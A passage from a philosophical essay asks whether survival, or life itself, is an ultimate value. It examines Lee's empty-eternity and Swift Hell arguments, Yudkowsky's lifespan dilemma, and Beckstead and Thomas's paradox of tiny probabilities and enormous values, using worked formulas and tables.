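Stolyarov also argues against the idea that a life must inevitably end to be an ultimate value. Some animals hardly seem to age. If rational beings had descended from tortoises instead of primates, he says, they might have had no fixed limit on their lifespans, and it would be odd to conclude that their lives lacked a kind of value ours have. He says that even an indestructible being with a human mind could enjoy music and games, or paint a picture to see its thoughts take physical form. He is probably right, but this contradicts Rand's argument, since such a being would have values with no risk of death.

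Touchstone (2018), in *On Life and Value within Objectivist Ethics*, separates two facts about death. Life is contingent because a person may die at any moment, and it is final because she will certainly die eventually. To see what each fact contributes, Touchstone compares a being that can live for at most ten years with one that does not age and could in principle live forever. Both can die in accidents, and for simplicity she treats all years as equally good. By her formula, they can expect to live this many years:

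| | Accidental death rate of 10% a year | Accidental death rate of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Being with a ten-year limit | 6.14 | 9.47 |
| Being that does not age | 10 | 100 |

Suppose both beings reduce their risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent by behaving better. The ageless being gains 90 years and the other gains just over three. But the ten-year being can measure its progress against its maximum lifespan, as its expected life rises from 61 to 95 per cent of ten years. The ageless being has no maximum, and 100 years is no larger a fraction of an endless life than ten. Touchstone argues that life would still be a fundamental value for the ageless being, because it must be alive to have anything else, but not its ultimate value, because it has no whole life to aim at.

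This changes Rand's argument, which relies only on the fact that living things can die. It also implies that a cure for ageing would make life less than an ultimate value, which Stolyarov finds absurd. It is hard to see why a goal needs a maximum. There is no largest possible sum of money, but a person who saves $90,000 has still done better than one who saves $3,000.

Touchstone herself qualifies the conclusion. The ageless being can compare its expected life with the longest it could achieve by behaving as well as possible, which in her example is 100 years. Reducing its risk then raises its expected life from 10 to 100 per cent of that maximum, which gives it something to aim at.

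That solution works only for a being that can die. A being with no risk of death cannot lengthen its life by behaving better, so a standard based on length gives it no reason to do one thing rather than another. Touchstone says that the quality of a life matters as well as its length, and such a being's choices could improve only the quality.

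## An empty eternal life and a minute of pure suffering

Moen thought that Rand's robot had no values because it had no feelings. A being that is conscious but never feels pleasure or pain is harder to judge. Suppose it sees an even grey for as long as it exists, and wants nothing. If being alive is good in itself, this being has a good life, and a longer one would be better.

Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970), an essay on whether dying is bad for the person who dies, named perception, desire, activity and thought as goods so general that they are part of any human life. When he reprinted the essay in *Mortal Questions* (1979), he added the stronger claim that if we set aside the elements of experience that make life better and those that make it worse, what remains is "not merely neutral: it is emphatically positive". On this view, a life can be worth living even when the bad in it outweighs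 the good, because the value of experience itself can make up the difference.

Nagel thought that enough evil could perhaps outweigh this value, and that more of it is better than less. Bach, for example, had more of it than Schubert because he lived longer. Nagel gave no value to bare biological survival, so he would see no gain in the drug that gives the condemned prisoner two more days of sleep. But if the drug kept the prisoner awake for those two days, looking at a grey blur without pain or boredom, Nagel's later view would give him a reason to take it.

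In *The value of life, Part II*, a lecture from his Yale course on death, the American philosopher Shelly Kagan contrasts two theories that treat life as a container. On the neutral container theory, a life is worth exactly what its contents are worth. On the valuable container theory, being alive has value of its own, so how well off a person is depends on the total value of the contents plus extra points for being alive. Kagan also discusses a "fantastic" version of the valuable container theory, on which being alive is worth so much that no contents, however horrible, could make a life not worth having.

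Only the fantastic version is fully survival-based, but a defender of survival is likely to retreat to the moderate version in response to the cases of the prisoner and the rabbi.

### Oysters, muzak and potatoes

Philosophers compared short, excellent lives with long, dull ones before they asked about empty ones. In *The Nature of Existence*, the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined an "oyster-like" life, with very little consciousness and very slightly more pleasure than pain. He argued that this life, if it lasted long enough, would be better than a million years of a rich human life, and eventually a million times better.

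In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Roger Crisp tells a story that BLTC Research reprints in *Haydn and the Oyster*. An angel offers a soul waiting in heaven a life on Earth as either the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The soul asks for Haydn's life, which will end at 77. The angel, who has been trying to get rid of the oyster's life for ages, offers to make it as long as the soul likes.

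In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared two futures he might have. In the Century of Ecstasy, he would live another hundred years of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he would live forever with nothing bad in his life, but his only pleasures would be muzak and potatoes. If every drab day has the same small value, the total must eventually exceed that of any century. Parfit accepted that each drab day would be worth living but still preferred the century, because he thought no amount of the lesser good could be as good for him.

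Richard Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, his Tanner Lectures at Stanford, takes a similar view of McTaggart's oyster. He thinks human goods outrank the oyster's pleasure, just as a student who writes some A papers is better than one who writes many more C papers. He also sets out other ways to resist McTaggart. The value of the oyster's days may not add up, because the oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts. Its pleasure may also stop being good for it after a while, or add smaller and smaller amounts of good whose total never exceeds some limit.

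Parfit raised a difficulty for his own answer. Mozart and muzak seem to belong to different categories, but Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other music is nearly as good as Haydn's, and so on down to muzak. If a large enough increase in length makes up for each small drop in quality, a chain of improvements leads from the Century of Ecstasy to the Drab Eternity. Breaking the chain requires finding a step where slightly worse music for a million times as long is no improvement. *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blog post that favors the oyster's life, argues that small amounts add up everywhere else. For example, enough amoebas together are larger than a whale.

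These arguments are hard to answer, but they all start from a life with some pleasure in it, such as the oyster's bath or Parfit's potatoes. Extra length can make up for weaker pleasure only if each year still has some value. An empty life has no pleasure, so someone who thinks that pleasure is good and life itself is neutral can reject the last step, where the last trace of pleasure disappears.

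### Paradise, Eternity and Swift Hell

In *The Neutrality of Life*, the philosopher Andrew Y. Lee (2022) uses empty lives to argue that life itself is worth nothing. He defines a life's overall, or global, value as the value of its character plus the value of life itself. He assumes that numbers can represent these values, and he considers only how good a life is for the person who lives it.

Lee thinks the main attraction of Nagel's view is the intuition that some lives are worth living even though the bad in them outweighs the good. Philosophers who share this intuition disagree about how bad such a life can be. According to Lee, Uriah Kriegel allows only moderately bad lives, Nagel very bad ones, and Bernard Schumacher almost any life at all. Lee's example, Bad Life, lasts 73 years, a typical human lifespan, and is as bad as it can be while still being, in the opinion of a defender of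 Nagel's view, just worth living.

He then describes three other lives:

- Paradise is an excellent life of normal length.
- Eternity is an empty life that never ends. It consists of neutral experiences of grey, with no pleasure or pain, no desires, no knowledge and no friends.
- Swift Hell is an awful life that lasts one minute.

It seems clear that Paradise is better than Eternity and that Swift Hell is not worth living. Lee argues that anyone who thinks life itself is good must deny one of these judgements. Which one they must deny depends on how the value of life itself changes with the life's length.

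The simplest answer is that life itself is worth *a* × length, where *a* is the value of being alive for one year. Nagel's remark about Bach and Schubert suggests something like this. Eternity then has infinite value, because nothing bad in it offsets the years, while Paradise has only finite value. Eternity is still worth more even if Paradise lasts 999,999,999,999,999 years, as Lee imagines.

The argument also works for finite lives. Suppose the contents of one year of Bad Life are worth −1. A year of life itself must then be worth at least 1 to make up for them. If the contents of a year in Paradise are worth 2, 73 years there are worth 73 × (2 + 1) = 219, and an empty life is better after 219 years. If they are worth 100, the empty life needs 7,373 years. A defender who thinks that even terrible lives are worth living has to give each year of life itself a high value, so on that view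 the empty life overtakes Paradise sooner.

A defender might say that everyone has this kind of trouble with large numbers. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better, and philosophers have not agreed on how to avoid it. Lee replies that the extra lives in Parfit's case are worth living by stipulation. Nobody has stipulated that an empty life has any value, so a person can avoid the verdict about Eternity by denying that such a life has any.

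### The same value for every life

Suppose instead that life itself is worth a fixed amount, *b*, however long it lasts. Eternity is then worth *b*, and Paradise is worth *b* plus the value of everything good in it, so Paradise is better.

But *b* has to be large enough to make up for the 73 bad years of Bad Life, and a creature that lives for one minute gets all of it. In Swift Hell, Lee therefore puts all the badness of Bad Life into a single minute. Since 73 years contain 38,368,800 minutes, this minute is about 38 million times as bad as an average minute of Bad Life. Its badness is still slightly less than *b*, so Swift Hell is worth living.

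A fixed value doesn't help a defender of survival anyway. Someone who has been alive for a minute already has all of *b*, and living to 73 or 900 would add nothing to it. If she wants to live longer, her reason must come from what the extra years contain.

### A value that levels off

The obvious compromise is a value that rises with length but never passes a limit, which is Kraut's last suggestion about the oyster applied to life itself. Lee's formula is

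value of life itself = *c* × length / (length + *n*)

where *c* is the limit and *n* is the number of years it takes to reach half of it. A minute of life gets almost nothing, so Swift Hell is no longer worth living, and an endless life gets no more than *c*.

Lee tests the formula with *n* = 73 and two new lives. Good Life also lasts 73 years and is exactly as good as Bad Life is bad. Short Hell lasts one year and is as bad as it can be while still being worth living according to the formula. In the table, ε is a very small positive number.

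| Life | Length | Life itself | Character | Global value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternity | endless | *c* | 0 | *c* |
| Good Life | 73 years | *c*/2 | *c*/2 − ε | *c* − ε |
| Bad Life | 73 years | *c*/2 | −*c*/2 + ε | ε |
| Short Hell | 1 year | *c*/74 | −*c*/74 + ε | ε |

An empty eternal life thus comes out slightly better than Good Life. Short Hell has a badness of *c*/74 in its only year, while Bad Life averages *c*/146 a year, so Short Hell is nearly twice as bad per year. Short Hell still counts as worth living, although Lee made Bad Life as bad as a defender would allow.

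Changing *n* improves one result and worsens the other. If a year of Bad Life again counts as −1, life itself must be worth 73 over a 73-year life, which means that *c* has to equal 73 + *n*. The trade-off then looks like this:

| *n* | Eternity beats any 73-year life whose character is worth less than | How bad a one-year life can be and still be worth living, compared with a year of Bad Life |
|---|---|---|
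| 1 | 1 | 37 times as bad |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 times as bad |
| 73 | 73 | 2 times as bad |
| 730 | 730 | 1.1 times as bad |

These results are less shocking than those of the first two formulas. With *n* = 73, Eternity is worth 146 and a Paradise worth 2 a year is worth 219, so Paradise is better. A life more than twice as bad per year as Bad Life is not worth living, however short it is. How strange the remaining verdicts are depends on how bad Bad Life is. If it is only mildly bad, as Kriegel might prefer, then Good Life is only mildly good, and ranking an eternity of nothing beside it is less absurd.

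Lee thinks Good Life is vastly better than Eternity, and most people would surely agree if Good Life is ordinary and fairly happy. The verdict about Short Hell also looks worse in a concrete case. A defender who thinks Bad Life is the worst that anyone could endure and still have a life worth living must say that a baby who suffers twice as badly and dies on her first birthday also had a life worth living.

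The compromise also undermines the intuition it was meant to protect, that it is good to go on living through a bad life. With *n* = 73, the value of each year of being alive falls from about 2 at birth to about 0.5 at 73, while the contents of each year of Bad Life stay at −1. Every year after about age 30 therefore makes the life worse. Bad Life is worth about 12.5 if it ends at 30 and almost nothing if it ends at 73, so the compromise implies that it would have been better for this life to end at 30.

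Over much longer periods, the total becomes very negative. Lee describes a life of 100,000 years that is slightly better per year than Bad Life. Its contents add up to nearly −100,000 while life itself contributes less than 146, so it isn't worth living. Lee suspects few defenders will like this. A defender could reasonably reply that a hundred thousand bad years are a dreadful prospect and that the formula gets this case right, but would then be giving up the belief that being alive makes up for a given level of misery however long it lasts.

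### An S-shaped curve

Lee mentions in a footnote that the value of life itself might follow an S-shaped curve. Very short lives would have little of this value, lives of normal length would have a lot, and extremely long lives would have only slightly more than normal ones. He answers that such a curve either makes the 100,000-year life not worth living or brings back a version of the original dilemma.

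The curve can avoid both of the verdicts that Lee finds most implausible. For example, the formula 79.6 × length⁴ / (length⁴ + 40⁴) gives 73 to a life of 73 years, so Bad Life is still just worth living. Eternity gets 79.6, well below Good Life's 146. One year of life gets about 0.00003, so Short Hell is not worth living, and Swift Hell certainly isn't. Of Lee's results, only the 100,000-year life remains, and a defender may be happy to accept it.

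The formula's problem is in the middle of the curve. It makes the thirty-sixth year of life worth about a hundred times as much as the sixth, although a child of five is just as much alive as a man of 35. A defender could reply that the man has a richer mind, or has had time to form plans and friendships. These are sensible things to value, but they are things a life contains rather than survival itself.

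### Tying the value of life to its contents

Another response is that the value a life has from being a life might depend on how varied its experiences are, not on its length. Eternity, which has only one kind of experience, would then get very little of this value. Lee replies with Diverse Hell, a life of pain, hunger, nausea, itching, anxiety and every other unpleasant feeling, each of them mild. This life is highly varied, but it is not worth living.

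To avoid cases like this, the value of life itself has to grow only with the good things in a life. An empty eternal life and a life of pure suffering then get no value from life itself, because they contain nothing good, and a bad life with some good in it may still be worth living. Lee admits that his argument cannot refute this view, but he objects that it no longer treats life itself as good. He compares it to saying that belief is valuable but that only beliefs amounting to knowledge have this value, when it would be simpler to say that knowledge is valuable.

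Nagel might say that Eternity is worthless because it lacks most of the goods he named: perception, desire, activity and thought. He could then easily reject Lee's first verdict, but he would be adding to the list of good things a life can contain, and Kagan's container would be neutral after all. The longer list doesn't obviously deal with the hells either, because a creature in torment perceives a great deal, thinks about its pain and desperately wants it to stop.

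The intuition behind Bad Life may come from overlooking some of the goods in a life. Lee suggests that when defenders imagine a bad life that is still worth living, they may be imagining one whose contents are good on balance. The surveys of people with locked-in syndrome make this plausible, since outsiders tend to see the paralysis and overlook whatever makes most of the respondents happy. Defenders could then keep their judgement that such lives are worth living and change only their view that the contents are bad on balance.

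### Ranking life below everything else

Parfit and Kraut ranked human goods above any amount of muzak or warm bath, and a defender of the theory could likewise rank every good and bad thing in a life above life itself. The smallest pleasure would then be worth more than an empty eternity, but the smallest pain would also outweigh any amount of life itself. A life perfectly balanced between good and bad would be worth living, and one more pinprick would make it not worth living. No version of Bad Life would be worth living, so Lee regards this ranking as giving up the theory.

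Life itself cannot consistently rank below good things while competing with bad ones if goods and bads also compete with each other, as they usually do. Such a ranking would put Good Life above Eternity and still let being alive make up for a bad life. Suppose, for example, that a fortnight's holiday is worth more than any amount of bare life. Enough days of toothache would outweigh the holiday, and under this ranking enough bare life would outweigh all that toothache. So enough bare life would outweigh the holiday after all.

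Lee also considers the idea that the value of life itself and the value of its contents are different kinds and can't be compared. That would block both his argument and Nagel's, since Nagel needs the value of experience to make up for the bad things in a life. A defender also can't say that a life is worth living if it has positive value of either kind, because Swift Hell would pass that test.

Giving life itself very little value softens both verdicts, and Lee (2018) finds this version of the theory more attractive in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?* But life itself could then make up for only very slight badness, whereas Nagel claimed it could make up for a great deal.

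### Averages

A defender might keep the simple formula, *a* × length, and compare lives by their average value per year instead of their total. Short Hell is then not worth living, and Eternity is worse than Good Life because a grey year is worth less than a good one. But the length of a life no longer counts at all. Lee describes Swift Heaven, a life of one minute that is slightly better on average than Paradise. By this measure, that minute is better than a whole life in Paradise, which is especially awkward for anyone who values survival.

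A more complicated method multiplies a life's average value per year by a scaled length, which grows more slowly each year. Lee shows that this gets his main cases right but goes wrong elsewhere. Suppose the first year adds 1 to the scaled length and each later year adds 90 per cent as much as the year before. A ten-year life with an average of 10 has a scaled length of 6.5 and is worth 65. If the person lives ten more years worth 2 each, her average falls to 6 and her scaled length rises to 8.8, so her life is now worth only 53. The method therefore implies that ten extra years, all good for her, made her life worse. It also implies that ten extra years of mild misery can improve a terrible life.

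MacLean objects to totals on other grounds, rejecting the economist and philosopher John Broome's claim that a life is worth simply the value of the good things in it. This does not help someone who defends the value of life itself, because Lee's argument doesn't require adding up separate pleasures. Lee allows the character of a life to depend on its overall shape, such as whether it gets better or worse over time.

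### Accepting one of the verdicts

No philosopher seems to have published a direct reply to Lee, but the debate about the value of consciousness has continued. In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, Kriegel discusses zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as people do but have no experiences. Most people feel that a zombie's life can't be good or bad for the zombie, and Kriegel considers five explanations of this, each with drawbacks. The intuition does not by itself support Nagel, because it makes consciousness necessary for a bad life as well as a good one.

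Sinem Elkatip Hatipoğlu (2023) suggests that if having a point of view is valuable in itself, its value has to do with knowledge. Even if this is right, it would not show that an empty life goes well for whoever lives it, which Lee denies.

A defender can also accept the verdict about Eternity. She could say that people cannot grasp very long periods, and that they imagine being bored in Eternity, although Lee's empty life contains no boredom because boredom is unpleasant. This is a fair criticism of anyone who finds Eternity horrifying, but it explains less well why people prefer Paradise, since even without boredom Eternity offers nothing to want. The size of the numbers cannot explain the whole preference either, because a theory that defends very bad lives may favour the grey life after only 219 years. Trying such an existence for a month, as Bryan Johnson proposed, would not help, because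 someone with no feelings or wishes would have nothing to report.

She must also accept a worse conclusion, that a life nearly as miserable as Bad Life can be better than 73 years in Paradise. If a year of life itself is worth 1, a year whose contents are worth −0.9 still adds 0.1 to the total, so a life made up of such years is better once it has lasted more than 2,190 years. Lee points out that, by the same reasoning, a large enough group of people whose lives all contain more bad than good would be better than any given group of people with excellent lives.

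A defender who accepts the other verdict must believe that a life consisting only of one minute of unimaginable torment was good for the creature that lived it. In his 2018 paper, Lee asks whether it would be better for a dental patient to be conscious during a root canal, and then supposes that the operation lasts for the patient's entire life. Very few people would want the patient to be awake. The defender of Swift Hell has to say that an anaesthetist who kept the creature from ever waking would have prevented a life worth living. Lee admits that someone who disagrees with him about milder pains may simply have different intuitions, and that further argument may not resolve the disagreement.

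People who want to make survival the highest good should probably accept the verdict about Eternity, since intuitions about pain are harder to explain away than intuitions about endless lives. The formula that leads to this verdict is also the only one of Lee's three that gives every extra year of life the same value. But if an empty eternity has infinite value, even a tiny chance of one is worth more than a guaranteed Paradise.

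## Risking death for a longer life, and one immortal life against many ordinary ones

Suppose a doctor has one dose of an elixir. She can give all of it to one dying child, who will then live forever, or divide it among a million dying children, who will each live for 80 more years. The children she does not treat will die today. Every year is good for whoever lives it, so the immortal child will not wither like Tithonus or stare at a grey blur. *some scary life extension dilemmas*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also assumes that added years are good.

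If a theory adds up years of life, the immortal child's infinite years outweigh the million people's 80 million, so the doctor should save the one child and let the million die. Most people would think this monstrous.

The objection holds even if, as a defender might reply, no medicine could give anyone infinite years because a person who never aged would eventually have a fatal accident. Austad estimates that people who never aged would live for 1,200 years on average, the same total as 15 children living 80 years each. The theory then implies that the doctor should let 14 children die to treat this one. If the average were above 80 million years, it would again imply that the doctor should treat the one child rather than the million.

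Even a tiny chance of immortality gives the same answer as a certainty. The usual way to value a gamble is by its expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An infinite value multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. By this reasoning, if the elixir had one chance in 10^100 of making the child immortal and otherwise did nothing, the doctor should still give it to her, even if dividing it would save everyone on Earth.

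People do not value their own lives by expected years alone. A post on the economics site Econlib (2018) describes a coin that gives you healthy immortality on heads and kills you at once on tails. Flipping it gives you an infinite expected number of years, but the writer suspected that almost nobody would do it. One reader said he would flip it at 90, or maybe 85. That is sensible if he is comparing the prize with the few years he would lose, but under a theory that maximises expected years, he has just as much reason to flip it at 25.

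Plain addition also cannot rank two immortals above one, because infinity plus infinity is still infinity. If the doctor found a second dose and could save the million as well as the one, the total would not rise. *On infinite ethics*, another online essay, raises a similar puzzle about a universe with infinitely many people like you. If they all choose as you do, giving $5,000 to charity saves infinitely many lives and sacrifices infinitely many family holidays, and it is unclear why one outweighs the other.

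One way to rank such totals is to count the years that people have lived by each future date. After T years, two immortals have lived 2T years and one has lived T, so two rank above one. But this method still ranks one immortal above the million children, because their total stops at 80 million years and the immortal passes it 80 million years from now.

### Counting lives, favouring the young or capping the years

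If the doctor counts lives saved instead of years, saving the million children is far better, though all of them will still die later. If the theory's measure is the number of deaths that never happen, making one child immortal counts as one and saving the million counts as zero. Someone who calls death humanity's core problem, as Cheng and Gries do, has some reason to count this way.

So the theory has to count postponed deaths. It then matters how many people the doctor saves but not how much longer they live, so she should save two 95-year-old men who would each gain a week rather than a ten-year-old child who would gain 80 years.

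Few people accept that. Another post on Econlib asks how many 80-year-olds' lives would equal the value of one 10-year-old's, and suggests at least 100 and probably closer to 1,000. The writer argues that the young lose more years and more healthy years when they die, and that their survivors miss them more. He puts remaining life expectancy at 69 years for the 10-year-old and 9 for the 80-year-old, so years alone would justify a ratio of only about eight.

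Newswav's *Would you save more lives or more years of life?* describes a survey of more than 14,000 people in 12 countries. Respondents chose between vaccinating one 55-year-old, with about 30 years left to live, and one or more 75-year-olds, with about 10 years left each. If only the total years matter, vaccinating the 55-year-old is equivalent to vaccinating three 75-year-olds. The researchers found that the answers did not entirely fit the values based on quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) that underlie much health policy.

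Giving priority to whoever would die youngest explains why a child comes before an old man. It doesn't help the doctor choose between the one child and the million, because they are all the same age. If the priority is strict and the one child is a day younger than the others, the doctor must give her the elixir.

A milder priority gives each extra year less weight than the one before. Suppose the nth year that a child gains counts for 1/n. Eighty years then count for about 5, and the million children together for about 5 million. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so an endless life still counts for more.

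The weights have to shrink fast enough to limit how much one person's years can be worth. The function that levels off, which Lee used for the value of life itself, does this. If its limit is *c* and it reaches half of that at 73 years, an endless life is worth *c* and an 80-year life about 0.52*c*. The doctor should then save the million, and two immortals are worth twice as much as one.

The ceiling solves both problems, but it makes late years almost worthless. A woman who has lived for 10,000 years already has more than 99 per cent of *c*, so letting her live forever adds only 0.7 per cent, while saving a newborn who will die on his first birthday adds 1.4 per cent. The theory would therefore let the woman die to give the baby one year, however much she was looking forward to the next ten thousand years. The argument for a ceiling is stronger when the question is how much risk a person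 should take for a longer life.

### Yudkowsky's lifespan dilemma

Some risks of death are worth taking. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, a paper on decision theory, describes a patient who can do nothing and die within weeks, or have an operation that will either give her a long, happy life or kill her immediately. She might reasonably choose the operation even if it seldom works, because she has little to lose.

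The paper also summarises an argument by the economist Robert Aumann. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, then however small the chance of winning, there is some prize for which a person should risk a long and happy life. Aumann took this as a reason to think there is a limit. The cryptographer Wei Dai made a similar argument about lifespan, and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky turned it into a series of trades in *The Lifespan Dilemma*.

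You begin with an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20 per cent chance of dying within the hour. The number of years is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, while the age of the universe in years has eleven digits.

Omega, an imaginary being that can do whatever it promises, offers you a trade for a penny. It will lower your chance of survival from 80 to 79.99992 per cent, but if you survive, you will live for 10^(10^(10^10)) years, a 1 followed by 10^(10^10) zeros. You accept, and Omega offers you another such trade for free. Each trade multiplies your chance of survival by 0.999999 and adds another ten to the bottom of the tower of exponents.

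Yudkowsky ends the series when your chance of survival is 1 in 10^1000. The number of trades, *k*, follows from

0.8 × 0.999999^*k* = 10^−1000

so that

*k* = ln(0.8 × 10^1000) / −ln(0.999999) ≈ 2,302.361949 / 0.0000010000005 ≈ 2,302,360,798.

The tower started with three tens and now has about 2,302,360,800, which is Yudkowsky's figure. At one trade a second, the bargaining would take 73 years, after which you would almost certainly die within the hour.

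Under a theory that maximises expected years, every one of those trades was worth making, since each cut the chance of survival by a millionth and lengthened the lifespan by a factor too large to write out. Counting later years for less does little to avoid this result if the total value of a life can still grow without limit. Yudkowsky notes that even if value rises only with the logarithm of lifespan, the first trade raises it from 10^10 to 10^(10^10).

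If you cared only about the number of tens in the tower, which grows far more slowly than the logarithm, you would stop after about a million trades, with about a 29 per cent chance of surviving. By then, one more ten would no longer be worth losing a millionth of your remaining chance of survival. But Omega can add more than one ten at a time. In Yudkowsky's second round of offers, it raises the number of tens from ten to a number that is itself a tower of ten tens, while the chance of survival falls only from 80 to 79.999999992 per cent. Anyone who accepted the first round would find it hard to explain refusing the second.

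Omega also offers to undo the whole first series for another penny. You gladly pay and are back where you started, two cents poorer. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who rejects the final outcome has to refuse some particular step, even though every step looks like the one before. He said the dilemma confused him, although he thought Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion had an obvious answer.

A reader's comment under the post suggests one reason to refuse the first trade. In it, someone asks Omega whether she may kill herself if she loses her lust for life. Omega says no, because even a tiny chance of suicide every ten billion years would make her almost certain to die long before the end. Omega therefore has to offer a life she cannot leave, with all the dangers of unconditional immortality. This is a good reason for most people to refuse, but it has no weight in a survival-based theory. If Omega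 keeps her happy with drugs, as it then promises, she needs another reason.

Another reader thought we can do no better than draw an arbitrary line, because human motives are not consistent with one another. That may be good advice to someone still bargaining, but a theory of what is good should explain why one trade is an improvement and the next is not. According to *Lifespan Dilemma*, a LessWrong wiki entry by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, rejecting the near-certain death seems to require either putting a ceiling on value or giving up expected value maximisation.

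### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem does not depend on that rule. They imagine that you are on your deathbed, with no afterlife, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then offers to swap that for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on.

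| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10^10 | 99.0% |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 50% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies your expected years by 9.99, so a theory that maximises expected years would have you take all 50,000 trades and almost certainly die that night. The philosopher Petra Kosonen points out in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that you could have stopped at ten billion years, with a better than 99 per cent chance of living that long.

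If everyone alive took all the trades, the chance that even one person would survive the night would be less than 1 in 600 billion. The problem therefore also affects theories about humanity's survival. A theory that values only the expected number of years people live implies that humanity should accept almost certain extinction for a tiny chance of a long enough future.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless: for any sure thing, however good, and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. It may be timid: in some cases, no increase in the size of a prize makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. Or it may violate transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

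If the ranking is not timid, the devil can always offer a bigger prize that makes up for a slightly smaller chance of winning. A long enough series of such trades leads from a certainty to a chance as small as he likes. If the ranking is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the ranking is reckless.

Giving up transitivity lets you say that each trade was an improvement and that the last ticket is still worse than the first. But it also makes you easy to exploit. You pay a penny for each improvement, then another penny to go back to the start, and the devil can begin again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think someone could fairly take their paradox as a reason to find its failure more likely.

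### The cost of caution

If the value of years has a ceiling, *c*, a person who already has a very good chance of a life worth nearly *c* should be timid and refuse to risk it for a longer one, which can add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical that the value of happy years has a ceiling, but they find the idea more plausible for one person's years than for other goods, and they cite Williams in support. If he was right that a person who lived forever would run out of things to want, this would explain why the value of her years levels off.

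A ceiling on value can produce extreme caution. Beckstead and Thomas compare a coin flip that gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails with one that gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 happy years is already near the ceiling, the extra second of misery can outweigh all the additional happy years.

Something similar happens if only survival counts. Suppose a newborn will live for ten billion years if a coin lands heads and for one hour if it lands tails. The formula I used for the doctor's choice implies that the child would be worse off with 10^80 years on heads if he also lost 17 seconds of the hour on tails.

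Timid rankings also depend on things that seem irrelevant. If the value of the whole world has a ceiling, the value of helping people now depends on how well things went in distant galaxies. If the value of a single life has a ceiling, the value of extra years depends on the person's past. Suppose two women have the same health, friends and possible futures, but one is 30 and the other has already lived for ten thousand years. Each can choose either 50 more years for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 more years and a 90 per cent chance of dying tonight. By the formula that levels off, the 1,000 years are worth less than three times as much as the 50 to the younger woman, but about 18 times as much to the older one. The formula therefore implies that the younger woman should refuse the gamble and the older one should accept it, although they differ only in age.

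Ignoring very small probabilities is another way to be timid. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would stop trading with the devil after 13,808 trades, when she would have only about one chance in a million of surviving the night. With a higher threshold, such as 1 per cent, she would have to ignore a nearly 1 per cent risk of dying tomorrow. Beckstead and Thomas add that this approach is absurdly sensitive to probability near the threshold, because a prize with a probability just below it, however large, can't be better than the smallest prize with a probability just above it.

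### Accepting the gamble

The reckless person avoids these problems, but she would give up a guaranteed hundred more years of life, which almost everyone would keep, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough life. Beckstead and Thomas show that she must also prefer a tiny chance of living forever to any guaranteed finite life, because she already prefers the same chance of some long finite life, and living forever is better still.

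With one further assumption, she will prefer a two-in-a-million chance of immortality, with death tonight otherwise, to a one-in-a-million chance of immortality, with a billion happy years otherwise. Beckstead and Thomas note that her main reason not to smoke might be that she could live long enough for someone to discover how to give her an infinite life, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

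Recklessness also leads to trouble with the St Petersburg gamble. The player flips a coin until it lands heads, and lives for 2 more years if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected number of years is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Recklessness therefore implies that a healthy woman with 60 years ahead of her should swap them for the gamble, although it has a 3 in 4 chance of giving her four years or less and only a 1 in 32 chance of giving her at least 60.

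Whatever result the game gives her, she would rather have another turn, because every possible result is finite. Kosonen shows how someone could exploit this preference. Suppose the woman has a slightly better version of the game, and knows that once she sees the result she will pay $100 to exchange it for a turn at the ordinary version. She should pay $50 now to prevent that exchange, although she could have kept the better game without paying anything by refusing every offer.

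Some philosophers still accept recklessness, which they also call fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* begins with a choice between spending $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain and spending it on research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the far future. He argues that the research is the better choice.

He doubts that intuitions about tiny probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

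This warning is fair, but it applies less to the devil's last ticket. People who refuse that ticket expect its holder to die tonight, and she almost certainly will, so they are not misjudging its chance of success.

Wilkinson's positive arguments rely on principles that seem hard to reject. One is that the better of two gambles should remain better when every prize is ten or a hundred times as large. A ceiling on the value of years violates this principle. With the formula that levels off, an even chance of 30 years is better than 10 years for certain, but an even chance of 3,000 years is worse than 1,000 years for certain.

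He allows exceptions for things like money and apples, which are valuable only for what they bring, because a hundredth apple may bring less than the first. He allows none for value itself. If a defender of survival says that years are like apples, she can limit how much value extra years add, but then survival is valuable for what it brings. If she says that survival is good in itself and that each year of it is as good as any other, she has no reason to stop trading a greater risk of death for a longer life.

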